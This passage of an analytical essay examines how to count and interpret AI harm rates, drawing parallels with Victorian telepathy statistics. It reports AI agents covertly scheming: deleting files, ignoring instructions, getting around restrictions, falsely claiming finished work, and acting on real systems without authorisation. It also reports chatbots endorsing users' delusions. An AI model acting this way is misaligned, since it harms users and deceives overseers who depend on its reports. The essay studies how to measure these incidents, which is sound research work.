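In medicine, Santoro finds no agreement on what to count. He describes three candidates:

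- **Every output of the model.** This includes risk scores and alerts that no doctor ever sees. One hospital stay can produce hundreds of them.
- **Every decision in which a clinician responds to the AI's recommendation.** This is closest to the moment when AI affects care, but most electronic health records don't mark such decisions.
- **Every patient encounter in which an AI system was active.** Hospitals can estimate this most easily, but it gives a trivial use of AI the same weight as one that determined the treatment.

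Suppose a hospital treats 1,000 patients with an AI system running. The system produces 200 outputs per patient, clinicians respond to five of them, and ten patients come to harm in ways that involve the AI. The hospital could truthfully report any of these rates:

| Denominator | Opportunities | Rate of harm |
|---|---:|---:|
| Model outputs | 200,000 | 1 in 20,000 |
| Clinical decisions | 5,000 | 1 in 500 |
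| Patient encounters | 1,000 | 1 in 100 |

If the company then updates the system so that it produces twice as many background scores, the first rate falls to 1 in 40,000, even though the same ten patients have been harmed. A rate per output is useful to an engineer tracking one model, but a company could improve it just by having the software produce more outputs. Patients would learn more from the rate per encounter, and a hospital checking how its doctors use the advice would want the rate per decision.

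None of these rates shows whether AI caused the harm. James's rule about matching the comparison applies here too. Santoro says someone must compare patients whose doctors had AI with similar patients whose doctors did not, and count both groups in the same way. He also wants hospitals to break the rates down by race, gender, insurance status and type of care, because a good average can hide poor results for one group.

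Other uses of AI lack even a disputed denominator. For example, Santoro cites an estimate that 99% of the largest American companies use software to track job applicants, but this doesn't show how many applicants the software turned down.

### What each method misses

Surveys, logs and usage records fail in different places, so an analyst can sometimes use one to cover a gap in another.

| Method | Where it helps | What it misses |
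|---|---|---|
| Survey of people about themselves | Covers every company's products and includes private experiences | Forgotten events, people who refuse to answer, and people who have died |
| Survey of people about their acquaintances | Can include people who have died or are too ill to answer | Anything that friends don't know about or misunderstand |
| Company logs | Record ordinary conversations as well as alarming ones | Other companies' users, and what happens after the user logs off |
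| Usage records, such as miles or weekly users | Give the number of opportunities | Whether anything went wrong, and how risky each opportunity was |

Suicide shows why the choice of source matters. A survey that asks people about themselves cannot include anyone who has died. A chatbot's log may contain the last conversation but not the death, and would look much the same if the person had simply stopped using the service. Relatives and coroners know about the death but may not have seen the conversation. A study that linked death records to logs would do better than any of these sources alone, but would need the company's cooperation and careful protection of privacy.

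Surveys are most useful for measuring behavior across companies, because each company's logs cover only its own users. Mengesha and colleagues cite a survey from October 2025 in which 35% of American adults under 50 said that they used AI tools at least weekly for mental health support. No single company could have produced that figure from its own logs. The figure does not measure the quality of the support.

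Mengesha and colleagues rank estimates by the evidence behind them. Direct measurement from an authoritative source comes first, then a combination of partial sources, then a range from experts. If the plausible range spans more than a factor of 100, they advise giving no estimate. They could not classify deepfake scams because criminals don't disclose how many people they target and most failed attempts go unreported.

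## Testing whether coincidences exceed chance

An investigator who knows how many visions people have and how often people die can work out how many visions should coincide with a death by luck:

expected coincidences = number of visions × chance that a given person dies on a given day × window in days.

If the real number of coincidences is much larger than the number expected by chance, luck is a poor explanation, but that doesn't make telepathy a good one. Much of the argument over Gurney's work was about whether ruling out luck was enough to support telepathy.

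### The calculation of 1894

Podmore, in *Apparitions and Thought-Transference* (1894), set out the working for the Census of Hallucinations. In England and Wales, 19.15 people in every 1,000 died each year, so the chance that a particular person would die on a particular day was about 1 in 19,000. The 12-hour limit applied both before and after the death, so the window was one day. After correcting for forgotten visions, it had about 1,300 visions of recognised living people. Luck should therefore have produced

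1,300 × 1/19,000 × 1 = about 0.07 coincidences.

The committee still had 30 coincidences after its deductions. Podmore, whose book came out just before the full report, gave 32 in 1,288 visions, but the difference between the two counts doesn't matter in practice.

If visions and deaths are unrelated, and every record is accurate, the chance of getting 30 or more coincidences is about 1 in 10^67. Podmore called it "preposterous" to attribute them to chance. The physicist William Barrett, one of the Society's founders, estimated that there were 440 times as many coincidences as chance would produce. Survival After Death's *Sir William Barrett* also quotes the committee, which held it to be "a proved fact" that the connection between deaths and apparitions "is not due to chance alone".

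### What it would take to explain the result away

People may have forgotten far more ordinary visions than the committee allowed for, but that alone can't explain the 30 coincidences. If all 30 were real, it would have taken about 570,000 visions for chance to produce that many. That is more than 400 times the committee's total, which already included a generous allowance for forgetting. It is also about 34 visions for each of the 17,000 people in the survey, most of whom said they had never had a hallucination of any kind.

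Mistaken dates could explain the result with far fewer errors. It would be enough for 30 people, about one respondent in 570, to have wrongly remembered a vision as coinciding with a death. Some of the 30 might also be cases that collectors had sought out, beyond those the committee had already allowed for.

Podmore thought that this sort of mistake had certainly happened. People reported 13 death-coincidences from the previous ten years. Their average age was 46, so they had lived about 36 years since the age of ten, where the count began. At the same rate, there should have been about 47 coincidences over the whole period, but they reported 65. Podmore concluded that about 18 were more or less spurious. In most of these, there had probably been a real vision and a real death, but not close together. He compared the vision and the death to a pair of stars that look like one from a distance.

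The recent cases may not be a reliable standard. If five of those 13 were also misdated, the other eight would imply only about 29 true coincidences over the whole period, and 36 of the 65 would be spurious. Podmore admitted that it wasn't safe to assume the recent cases were free of the same errors. He also thought that perhaps only a fifth of the 65 were as well supported as the cases he had chosen for his own book.

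Still, the committee had already discounted more than half of the 65 coincidences. Although 30 mistakes would be few among 17,000 people, a critic who attributes the coincidences to chance has to discount nearly all of the 30 that remain.

Far fewer than 30 coincidences would have been enough for the calculation. When luck should produce 0.07 coincidences, the chance of two or more is about 1 in 450, and of three or more about 1 in 20,000. Three cases would have been harder to dismiss than 30 of mixed quality if no collector had picked them out and each had a letter that the witness had demonstrably posted before the news arrived. The committee would have done better to put more of its effort into finding three such cases.

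### When the dying person was already ill

The figure of 1 in 19,000 applies to an average person, but people may have visions of elderly parents more often than of healthy young cousins. Even if the people in the visions died at five times the average rate, chance would produce only about 0.34 coincidences.

Serious illness matters much more, because somebody in the last month of life has roughly a 1 in 30 chance of dying on any given day. If 130 of the 1,300 visions were of such people, about four would coincide with the death by chance, which is about 60 times the committee's figure for the whole survey. Four is still well short of the 30 coincidences reported, but the odds against chance depend on who was ill.

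Gurney and Peirce had already argued about a related problem, the witness's anxiety. In *Remarks on Professor Peirce's Paper*, Gurney pointed out that anxiety comes in every degree and that nobody can measure it accurately. He thought logic required him to exclude a case only if the anxiety was acute enough to be a probable cause of the vision. For the 1894 calculation, the committee excluded nine cases because the witness had probably been anxious.

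Gurney's rule deals with one of the two difficulties. It removes visions that worry might have caused, but it leaves in visions of dying people whose friends were calm about the illness. Even if those visions had nothing to do with the illness, they were far more likely than 1 in 19,000 to fall on the day of the death. The right calculation would give each person a separate chance of dying, based on age and health at the time of the vision, but nobody had the records for that.

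### Newcomb, and the size of the audience

Before *Phantasms of the Living* came out, the American astronomer Simon Newcomb and Gurney argued in letters to the journal *Science* about whether chance could explain crisis apparitions. The Society for Psychical Research reprinted the letters in 1885. *Spontaneous Apparitions and NDEs*, a catalogue of the Society's old papers, lists Newcomb as the sceptic.

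The case for chance is strongest when calculated from the whole population. England and Wales had about 26 million people in the early 1880s. Gurney's first survey implied one visual hallucination a year for every 3,000 people, or nearly 9,000 a year. If all of these were visions of recognisable living people, chance would produce about one death-coincidence every two years, or five or six over the survey's twelve years. If people forget three visions in four, as the later committee believed, chance would produce four times as many, or about 22.

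That is close to the number of Gurney's 31 best cases that remain after the weakest are removed. But chance would account for them only if he had heard about nearly every such coincidence in the country. If his appeals reached 300,000 people, then on the same assumptions chance would produce about 0.25 coincidences among them in twelve years.

The result changes by a factor of nearly 90 depending on how many people Gurney's appeals reached, a number that was only ever guessed. The later census avoided this problem by questioning a known number of people.

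### Peirce and the trillions

Gurney calculated odds of trillions to one against the coincidences occurring by chance. Peirce complained that these "enormous odds" in favour of ghosts would "captivate the ignorant" and repel thinking people, because no human certainty reaches trillions or even billions to one.

Gurney answered that Peirce had misdescribed the figure, which gave the odds against a series of coincidences having happened by chance alone, not how likely ghosts were. Peirce still objected, writing in a rejoinder quoted by Psi Encyclopedia that if Gurney's figures meant anything, the telepathic theory would be more probable than the existence of the outside world, or of Peirce himself.

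Gurney was right about the logic. The odds against a fair coin landing heads 40 times in a row are about a trillion to one, but a coin that does so may have two heads. Ruling out a fair coin doesn't show that someone influenced it by thought.

Peirce was right about the arithmetic in practice. A figure in the trillions is correct only if the dates, the death rate and the estimated number of visions are all correct, and nobody can be a trillion to one sure of that. If the chance of a serious mistake is as high as 1 in 100, it doesn't matter whether the odds against luck are a million to one or 10^67 to one, because either figure makes luck so unlikely that the remaining choice is between telepathy and error.

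That choice depends heavily on how probable telepathy seemed beforehand. Peirce put the odds against it at thousands to one. Suppose they were 5,000 to one, and that telepathy would certainly have produced the survey's result, while error had a 1 in 100 chance of producing it. The odds against telepathy then fall to 50 to one, so Peirce should have taken it more seriously but still not believed it. Someone who first thought telepathy as likely as not would end up with odds of 100 to one in favour.

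Gurney and colleagues were much closer to the second position. Before turning to apparitions, they described experiments in which people seemed to guess cards, names and numbers that someone else was thinking of. They believed these experiments had already shown that telepathy exists, so visions at the time of a death would only be a more dramatic form of it. If the experiments were unsound, Gurney and colleagues lose most of their prior reason to attribute the visions to telepathy.

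Peirce justified his doubts by arguing that every cause known to science operates almost everywhere and all the time, whereas telepathy apparently operated hardly ever. Psi Encyclopedia objects that many human abilities depend on circumstances, and that telepathy might be common but mostly unconscious. The first point is fair, but the second makes the theory harder to test, because any number of failures would then be consistent with it.

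Podmore, one of Gurney's collaborators, took a position between them. He said that the calculation ruled out chance but did not establish telepathy, since the committee might have underestimated exaggeration and false memory. In his view, the survey had found either a new way for minds to communicate or "merely a new source of fallacy in human testimony", and both were worth investigating. In his preface he wrote that the evidence he was presenting, including the experiments, was hardly adequate to establish telepathy as a fact.

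### Sticks in a bundle

Gurney knew that most of his cases had flaws. He argued that this mattered less than it seemed, because one bad case would not ruin the argument. He compared the cases to a bundle of sticks, which can be too strong to break even if each stick is weak. A critic would have to explain every case separately, with a long list of misdated letters, lying servants and mistaken identities instead of a single cause.

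The argument works for some kinds of evidence. If ten strangers each describe the same car leaving a robbery, their agreement is impressive even if all ten have poor eyesight. But the witnesses must be independent, and the detective must also hear from people who saw a different car.

A likelihood ratio makes the second condition precise. It is the probability of a piece of evidence if one explanation is true, divided by its probability if the other is true. A ratio above 1 favours the first explanation, one below 1 favours the second, and one equal to 1 favours neither. For independent pieces of evidence, the ratios multiply.

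Suppose an investigator asks people at random about their visions and records every answer. Suppose also that one vision in 40 coincides with a death if telepathy is real, and one in 19,000 if it isn't. Each vision that coincides with a death then has a likelihood ratio of 19,000 ÷ 40 = 475 in favour of telepathy. Each vision that doesn't has a ratio of about 0.975, which is slight evidence against it. A run of 1,000 visions without a coincidence would therefore be very strong evidence against telepathy.

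If a second investigator keeps only the visions that coincide with a death and discards the rest, every vision in the file will coincide with one whether or not telepathy is real. The ratio for each case is then 1 ÷ 1 = 1, and multiplying the ratios still gives 1, whether there are ten cases or 702.

The number of coincidences on file could still be informative if the investigator knew how many visions had occurred and what share of the coincidences had been reported to him. Without those numbers, he can't tell whether additional letters are evidence that coincidences exceed chance or only that more people have read his appeal.

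A survey fixes this problem but not the first one, the lack of independence between reports. Gurney argued that his cases resembled one another too closely to be the product of many unconnected mistakes. He also noted that they lacked certain sensational details that were common in poorly supported ghost stories and that telepathy could not explain. But the mistakes were connected, because people in different households tend to misremember a vision as closer to the date of a death than it was, and the same investigator then checks their stories against the same rules. If he follows those rules in moving doubtful stories to a supplement, the remaining cases will look alike.

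The effect of shared errors is easy to underestimate. The census recorded 30 coincidences and 1,270 other visions, and this example again assumes that one vision in 40 coincides if telepathy is real. If there is no telepathy but bad memory makes one vision in 100 look like a coincidence, the whole survey favours telepathy by about 3,300 to one. If bad memory does this to one vision in 60, the survey favours telepathy by only about four to one. If it does this to one in 40, the survey favours neither. The verdict therefore depends on the error rate, which nobody measured and the committee had no way to determine.

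### Psychosis among a billion chatbot users

The same kind of calculation applies to AI psychosis. About a billion people use chatbots every week. Epidemiologists typically find something like 25 new cases of psychotic disorder per 100,000 people a year, although the rate varies several-fold between places. If chatbot users fall ill at that rate, then

1,000,000,000 × 25/100,000 = 250,000

of them will develop psychosis in a year, or nearly 5,000 a week, even if chatbots have no effect whatever. By definition a weekly user has talked to a chatbot within the past week, so nearly all of these people will have done so shortly before falling ill. With a window of a week, the coincidence is practically guaranteed.

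Chance would still produce many cases under a stricter definition. If one user in 100 talks to a chatbot for hours every day, about 2,500 of these heavy users will develop psychosis in a year at the ordinary rate. The real number is probably higher, because the illness can itself cause long conversations, as when someone who is becoming psychotic stops sleeping, avoids friends and spends the night typing.

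Alexander's survey of his Astral Codex Ten readers gives a loose estimate of 1 case of AI psychosis per 10,000 people a year and a strict estimate of 1 per 100,000. Among a billion users, those rates would mean 100,000 and 10,000 cases a year, both well below 250,000.

The loose estimate is too broad for a fair comparison because it includes people who were already psychotic and people who had only picked up odd ideas. Excluding them leaves at most 25 new psychoses among the 60 classified cases, or about 4 per 100,000 people a year, a sixth of the ordinary rate.

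Readers reported only the illnesses they connected with AI, not every illness among their friends, so the survey does not show that chatbots are harmless or protective. Its result is consistent with two possibilities. The 4 cases per 100,000 might be part of the ordinary 25, in which case these people would have fallen ill anyway, but with delusions about something else, such as the secret police. Or the 4 might be additional, in which case the total has risen to 29.

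To test whether psychosis is more common among chatbot users, researchers would need to count new cases among them and among similar people who don't use chatbots. For an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 25 to 29 cases per 100,000 people a year at the usual standard of statistical significance, each group would need about 2.6 million people followed for a year. National health records could cover that many people, but researchers would also need to know who used chatbots and how much. Heavy users may differ from other people in ways that affect their mental health, so even a clear difference between the groups would not by itself show that chatbots caused it.

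### Masley's argument

Masley (2025) used numbers of this kind to argue, in *Stories of AI turning users delusional don't make sense*, that the news stories should not alarm anyone. He calls his figures very rough. He describes himself as a critic of AI who wants other critics to use better arguments.

Masley starts with the roughly 24 million people worldwide who have schizophrenia and the 40 million who have bipolar disorder. Using published estimates of how many of them have religious delusions, he calculates that 12 to 18 million people are especially prone to such delusions. The higher figure is about one person in 444. At that rate, if chatbot users are typical, 2.25 million of them were already prone to religious delusions before using a chatbot. Masley then supposes, based on an alarmed article, that 10,000 users believe a chatbot is God. That is one user in 100,000, which he does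 not find surprising.

He is right that there can be thousands of sad stories about a harmless product if a billion people use it. His example is a woman who once built an elaborate religious delusion around cans of an energy drink. It is hard to see what the manufacturer should have done differently.

But this comparison was almost certain to find nothing surprising. Even if a million users thought that a chatbot was God, that would still be fewer than 2.25 million. The test is weak because a product would pass it even with a hundred times as many cases. The comparison is also mismatched, because being prone to religious delusions over a lifetime is different from having one this year about this product.

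Masley also attributes the increase in stories in April and May 2025 to growth in ChatGPT's weekly users. They roughly doubled at about that time, so any group of users with strange beliefs should have doubled as well. That is plausible, but the flattering GPT-4o update also came out in late April and might have produced more such stories. Growth alone would leave the number of cases per user unchanged. If the update contributed, cases per user should have risen, then fallen after OpenAI withdrew it. A count of news stories can't separate the two explanations, because journalists had also begun to look for such cases.

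### What the conversation can add

We can infer little about any one person from an ordinary rate of illness. Suppose that chatbots raise the rate from 25 to 29 per 100,000 a year. Then 4 of every 29 cases, or about 14%, would not have happened without them. Without other information, that is the probability that a chatbot made the difference in a particular case. Across a billion users, the same increase would add 40,000 illnesses a year, so an effect too small to notice in most countries' statistics could still be a very large harm.

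The conversation log can change that 14% substantially. It shows who first brought up the delusion, whether the chatbot disputed or embellished it, and what the chatbot advised about sleep, medicine or worried relatives. In a hypothetical log, a user mentions a vague idea about hidden messages, the chatbot tells him he has been chosen to decode them, and he then follows its advice to stop taking his medication. If such a log were six times as common in illnesses that a chatbot had caused as in those it hadn't, the probability would rise from 14% to about 49%. A log in which the chatbot repeatedly urged the user to see a doctor would lower the probability.

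Gurney had nothing comparable, because there was no message between the two people for him to read.

Even a full log can be misleading, because it starts only when the user opens the chatbot. Alexander writes in Astral Codex Ten that a relative of his, a retired businessman, has worked on and off for years on a theory of evolution based on quantum mechanics, and recently returned to it with a chatbot's help. Alexander says that if he had known the man less well, he would have thought the chatbot had caused the theory. An investigator should therefore ask relatives and check old letters and emails before deciding where an idea began.

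Masley maintains that ChatGPT endorses a delusion only after the user has pressed it hard. An engineer could test this by sending the opening messages from real cases several hundred times to the version of the model each person used, and counting how often it endorses the delusion. If it does so readily, the user didn't need to press it. The result would show how the product tends to respond, but not whether the endorsement made anyone ill.

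Chatbot harm also needs less evidence than telepathy to be believable. Psychiatrists have long known of a rare condition, *folie à deux*, in which a psychotic person's delusion spreads to someone who lives with them and sees few other people. Separating the two usually cures the second person. Alexander suggests that a chatbot may do something similar to an isolated user by returning each odd idea in a slightly stronger form. This theory is unproven, but it only requires that one party to a conversation can influence the other.

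Suppose someone puts the odds against a chatbot having contributed to a particular breakdown at four to one, and the odds against telepathy at 5,000 to one. Evidence with a likelihood ratio of 100 for each claim would change the odds to 25 to one in favour of the chatbot having contributed, and 50 to one against telepathy.

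## Reading a rising or falling count

Masley attributed the wave of stories in spring 2025 to a doubling of ChatGPT's users. A count rises with the amount of use, the harm per use, and the chance that someone reports the harm, and these three can move in opposite directions.

Suppose an AI agent performs 1 million tasks in its first year and does harm in one of every 1,000. That makes 1,000 harms, and if people report one in 50, a database gains 20 reports. The next year the agent performs 3 million tasks and does harm in one of every 1,500. That makes 2,000 harms and, at the same reporting rate, 40 reports. The count has doubled, although the risk per task has fallen by a third. Someone deciding whether to use the agent should care most about the lower risk, but a regulator also has to worry about the extra 1,000 harms.

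American regulators recorded 537 driverless-car incidents involving injury or property damage in 2024 and 1,021 in 2025. Mengesha and colleagues estimate that the cars covered about 57 million miles in the first year and 187 million in the second, so the rate fell from 9.4 to 5.4 incidents per million miles.

The 2025 mileage is partly guesswork because it was scaled up from Waymo's own mileage using the average of two estimates of the company's share of the industry, 49% and 68%. The lower share alone would give a rate of about 4.4 and the higher one about 7.5, so the rate falls either way. The law also requires companies to report these crashes, so the chance that a crash is reported should stay fairly steady unless the rules change.

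### Counting misbehaving agents on X

The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a London think tank, has built a count that doesn't depend on journalists. In *Scheming in the wild*, Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026) searched the social network X for evidence of scheming, which they define as covertly pursuing goals that conflict with what an AI system's users or developers want. They also included "scheming-related" behaviour, in which a system acted against someone's wishes or concealed something but did not clearly do both.

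They worked in four steps:

- They collected 3,391,950 posts from 12 October 2025 to 12 March 2026. Each mentioned AI, used a word that suggested scheming or alarm, and included either an image or a link to a shared conversation.
- A cheap language model discarded posts that looked irrelevant, with instructions to keep the doubtful ones. That left 183,420.
- A stronger model, Claude Opus 4.6, read each remaining post and its screenshots and scored the evidence from 0 to 9. A score of 5 required a transcript or screenshot for which an ordinary error was the less plausible explanation. The researchers treated the 895 posts that scored 5 or more as credible.
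- Software merged posts about the same event, and the researchers checked the larger groups. This left 698 distinct incidents.

The merging was important because one story, about an agent that deleted a user's emails, accounted for 112 posts.

Most of the incidents were minor. Typically an agent deleted files, ignored an instruction, found a way around a restriction or claimed to have done work it hadn't. Of the 698 incidents, 516 had the minimum score of 5, one scored 8 and none scored 9. The researchers found no catastrophes, and they concede that in some of the most harmful cases the agent may have misunderstood its instructions. They did not routinely contact the people who posted, and anyone can fake a screenshot.

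To test the scoring, two experts scored 52 posts. Their agreement was 0.70 on a version of Cohen's kappa that penalises large disagreements more than small ones. Claude's agreement with the experts' combined scores was 0.77, the highest among nine models.

That is a good result for a small test, but the researchers had picked the 52 posts to include examples of each behaviour. In the real collection, only about one screened post in 200 qualified. If Claude wrongly accepted one post in 1,000, about 180 of the 895 credible posts would be mistakes, and a test on 52 posts would be very unlikely to reveal that error rate.

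### What the rise on X rules out

The researchers counted 65 incidents in the first 32 days and 319 in the last 32. This 4.9-fold rise, from about two a day to about ten, is far too large to be due to chance.

The researchers compared the number of credible incidents with two other series. Posts that passed the first screen rose 1.7-fold, and posts that combined AI with a negative reaction rose 1.3-fold. If people had just started complaining about AI more often, credible incidents should have grown about as fast as the complaints. Instead, incidents rose from 0.21% to 0.61% of screened posts.

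The comparison also rules out a steady rate of false alarms as the cause. One mistake per 1,000 screened posts would have added about 31 false incidents in the first period and 53 in the last. Removing them would leave 34 and 266, an even steeper rise.

More talk about AI may still explain part of the increase. The researchers' statistical model estimates that incidents grew by about 47% a month. Adjusting for the volume of both kinds of post lowers the implied growth to roughly 27% a month.

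A larger problem is that both comparison series count posts, not how much people used AI agents. Agents can delete files, which a chatbot that only answers questions can't do. Several companies released models designed for agent work during those months, and OpenClaw, a free framework for running agents, appeared in November. If people gave agents five times as many tasks in the last month as in the first, that could account for the whole rise.

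People may also have started posting better evidence. An agent often displays the commands it runs, so a user can take a screenshot of the command that deleted a folder. That screenshot is more likely to score 5 than a vague complaint about a chatbot's honesty, even if the two systems misbehave equally often.

The mix of users may have changed too. X has many technology professionals, who might have adopted agents early and known how to restrict them. If less experienced people followed and gave their agents free access to everything, harm per use could rise without any model becoming worse.

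The invented combinations below would each produce the same 4.9-fold rise:

| Use of agents | Misbehaviour per use | Chance of a credible post | Incidents counted |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| × 4.9 | × 1 | × 1 | × 4.9 |
| × 3.5 | × 0.7 | × 2 | × 4.9 |
| × 1.75 | × 2 | × 1.4 | × 4.9 |

Agents became safer in the second row and twice as likely to misbehave in the third. Shaffer Shane and colleagues acknowledge that wider use or changes in reporting could explain their result, and that measuring a model's tendency to scheme would require knowing how many interactions gave it the chance to scheme when it didn't. Their study is good evidence that ordinary users experience these incidents and that many more people were posting credible accounts of them by March, but it is weak evidence that the models themselves were getting worse.

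### The choice of starting month

The Centre kept counting after the study ended. The News International's *AI 'loss of control' cases nearly double in a month* (2026) reported more than 300 cases in July, almost twice as many as in June. A Chinese report, IT之家's *报告称2026年已记录1664起AI失控事件，7月环比增93.76%* (2026), gives the exact figures as 158 in June and 306 in July.

The arithmetic is correct, but July averaged ten incidents a day, the same as the study's last 32 days in late winter. If the Centre's method stayed the same, the count had halved by June and then returned to its earlier level. A journalist who compared June with March could have reported, just as misleadingly, that AI misbehaviour had halved. IT之家 gives a total of 1,664 incidents for 2026. If that covers January to July, the first five months averaged 240 each, so June was an unusually low baseline.

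### More harm, but less per conversation

Mengesha and colleagues tried to supply the missing denominator for chatbots and self-harm. The handful of individual cases in the AI Incident Database says little about risk, so the researchers estimated the totals from other sources:

- From ChatGPT's user numbers and its share of web traffic, they estimated that weekly chatbot users in the United States rose from about 34 million in January 2024 to 243 million in December 2025.
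- They applied OpenAI's weekly figure of 0.15% for suicidal conversations to all of these users. This gave about 4 million relevant conversations in 2024 and 12 million in 2025.
- Using OpenAI's tests of its own models, they assumed that the chatbot responded badly in about 60% of these conversations until July 2025, 20% in August and September, and 8% from October. This gave about 2.4 million bad responses in 2024 and 4 million in 2025.

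Bad responses therefore rose by two thirds, but the rate fell from 0.60 per relevant conversation (2.4 ÷ 4) to 0.33 (4 ÷ 12).

One company published the 0.15% figure in one month, and the estimate applies it to two whole years and every company's chatbots. If the true share in 2024 was 0.3%, there would have been 8 million relevant conversations and 4.8 million bad responses that year, and the total harm would have fallen in 2025 instead of rising. But the rate for 2024 would still be 0.60, because doubling the share doubles both the conversations and the bad responses.

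The fall in the rate depends almost entirely on OpenAI's tests. The researchers had no results for models older than GPT-4o, so they assumed that model's rate of 0.60 for all of 2024. OpenAI had also deliberately tested difficult conversations, so 60% probably overstates how often ordinary ones went wrong. Other companies' chatbots may not have improved as much. If they handled a third of the conversations in 2025 and still responded badly to 60% of them, the overall rate would have fallen only to about 0.42.

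Mengesha and colleagues call a trend "mitigating" when exposure rises but harm per exposure falls, and "escalating" when both rise. They give "mitigating" a weight of 58.6%, "escalating" 9.8%, and "unclassifiable" 31.6%. To calculate these weights, they assumed that their totals could be wrong by a factor of about 2 for bad responses and 1.5 for conversations, then simulated many possible values. The rate falls in roughly 82% of the simulations, but the method moves some of that weight to "unclassifiable" because the direction is uncertain.

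The simulation treats errors in the two totals as unrelated, but both totals come from the same user numbers, so errors in those numbers would largely cancel in the rate. The simulation therefore overstates the uncertainty from that source. But the factors of 2 and 1.5 are rough judgements and may be too small to cover the gap between OpenAI's tests and real conversations. The fall in the rate is plausible, and the researchers are right to give it only medium confidence.

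### Incidents compared with use

*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) takes a broader approach and reaches a more encouraging result. It combines several measures of incidents involving the most advanced AI, including database entries, lawsuits, banned accounts and content that companies had removed, and compares them with measures of use, such as active users, messages and business spending. Between 2023 and 2025 the incident index rose 3.8-fold and the usage index 19-fold, so incidents per unit of use fell by about 80%. Leaving out any single measure still produced a fall of at least 69%.

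The lead author works for an AI insurance company, which has an interest in showing that the risk is insurable, but the report openly describes the weaknesses of the indices. For example, the usage index includes the amount of text that models process. Newer models write long chains of reasoning before they answer, so this figure can rise sharply even if people ask the same number of questions.

The only comparison within a single company is much less dramatic. OpenAI's content moderation reports and actions rose 5.1-fold between 2024 and 2025, while daily messages to ChatGPT rose 5.8-fold, so reports and actions per message fell by about 12%. The actual improvement could be larger, because a company that invests in detection finds more violations.

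The count would also have fallen by 80% if AI had become no safer but people had become 80% less likely to report a problem. Trout and colleagues suspect that under-reporting to the AI Incident Database is growing, as failures become routine and attract less coverage. If they are right, part of the apparent improvement is a decline in reporting.

### Publicity and familiarity

Drug regulators have seen how strongly publicity can affect the number of reports. In 2007 the maker of a thyroid drug sold in New Zealand changed the tablets' appearance and inactive ingredients but kept the active ingredient. The national monitoring centre had received 14 reports of side effects from the drug in the previous 30 years. Over the next 18 months, amid heavy press and television coverage, it received more than 1,400. Some patients may well have reacted badly to the new tablets, but the coverage must have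 caused much of the 2,000-fold rise in the monthly rate.

Publicity about AI could work the same way. Someone whose agent deletes a folder may blame a bad instruction and forget about it. After reading about rogue agents, the same person may decide that theirs was one and post a screenshot.

The July 2026 rise came around the time of many news stories about AI misbehaviour. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening*, several cases had surfaced within a few weeks in which advanced models exceeded their limits and acted on real systems without authorisation. The news stories may have prompted more people to post, but a real increase in misbehaviour could have produced both the stories and the posts.

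Publicity can also add to a count directly. The OECD's software picked up a news story about the July total and made it a separate entry, *Record Surge in AI Loss of Control Incidents Raises Safety Concerns* (2026). A total of the OECD's entries therefore includes an article about another organisation's count.

Familiarity, by contrast, reduces reporting. Reports about a new drug often rise for about two years and then decline, even if doctors keep prescribing it. Specialists call this the Weber effect, although later research found that many drugs don't follow the pattern. One likely reason for the decline is that doctors stop reporting reactions they have come to expect. Similarly, the first lawyer to file court precedents invented by a chatbot made international news, but a local paper might not cover the five-hundredth. A database built on news reports could therefore show fewer such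 filings even as courts received more.

Dividing the number of incident stories by the amount of AI news still doesn't reliably show whether risk is rising or falling. The OECD notes that AI incidents seem to be getting more media attention but have fallen as a share of all AI news. If stories about incidents double while all stories about AI triple, the share falls by a third. This could happen because excitement among investors leads to more stories about AI, regardless of any change in risk.

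### When a bias cancels out

Mengesha and colleagues argue that trends are more reliable than totals because stable biases cancel out, as long as the measurement method stays the same. If people report 2% of harms in both years, twice as many reports means twice as many harms, and an analyst doesn't need to know the rate. The X study surely missed most misbehaviour, but that alone would not distort its trend. But if the reporting rate rises from 2% to 3%, the count goes up by half even if the number of harms doesn't change.

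A bias can also fail to cancel when nobody's reporting habits change. Suppose a database records about 33% of shocking chatbot outbursts but only 0.2% of unfair loan refusals, as in the earlier invented example. In the first year there are 1,000 of each, and the database records about 329 incidents. In the second year there are 500 outbursts and 3,000 loan refusals, and it records about 170. The count has fallen by almost half while the number of harms has risen by 75%, because the harm has shifted towards the type that the database rarely records.

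A count by date of entry also partly reflects how much work the editors did. The AI Incident Database assigned 101 incident numbers from August to October 2025, according to Atherton (2025), and added 148 incidents from May to July 2026. Part of that increase of nearly half came from Atherton's search of the Kosovo press, which produced at least 15 of the later incidents. Some incidents in the 2025 batch belonged to previous months but had come to light late or waited to be processed.

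Counting by the date of the event avoids that problem but undercounts recent incidents, because editors haven't entered them all yet. If 100 incidents happen every quarter and editors enter 60 of them before the quarter ends, a chart drawn at the end of the quarter will show a 40% fall that disappears once they enter the rest. Our World in Data warns that the database's figures for past years keep changing. Mengesha and colleagues' software leaves out the latest three months when it chooses which periods to compare.

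The Census of Hallucinations had the opposite problem, because its respondents had forgotten many of their older hallucinations. Someone who took their answers at face value would have concluded that hallucinations had suddenly become much more common among Victorians.

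## Designing a reporting scheme that corrects these faults

It is easier to prevent these faults than to adjust for them later. The committee behind the Census of Hallucinations had to guess how many visions people had forgotten, because nobody had asked them to write their visions down at the time. Other industries have had decades to work on similar problems. Wei and Heim (2026), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, compared nine of them in the United States: nuclear power, aviation, pesticides, pharmaceuticals, cybersecurity, dams, rail, workplace safety and healthcare. They sorted the schemes by seven choices that a designer has to make:

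- what the scheme is for (learning from failures, or holding someone accountable)
- who sends in reports, and who receives them
- what type of incident it covers (safety, security or people's rights)
- how far things must have gone, from a hazard through a near miss to actual harm
- whether the law requires reports
- who may know the reporter's name
- what the recipient does next, such as sharing a warning, ordering an audit or imposing a fine

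A designer who wants to know how often something happens faces an eighth choice, which is how to count the opportunities for it.

### Start with the purpose

Wei and Heim say that schemes meant for both learning and punishment are rare, because the two goals usually call for opposite designs. People won't volunteer their mistakes to an agency that may fine them, so a government that wants both may need two schemes.

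Estimating rates is a third purpose, and it needs different data from the other two. Someone trying to learn from failures wants strange, detailed cases, whether or not they are typical. An enforcer wants names and evidence that will stand up in court. Someone estimating a rate can do without most of that, but needs either every case or a random sample, along with a measure of exposure. Gurney's 702 accounts suited the first purpose reasonably well. Peirce would have had less to object to if Gurney had used them only to describe what such experiences are like, and had used a survey to estimate the odds.

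### Who reports, and what triggers a report

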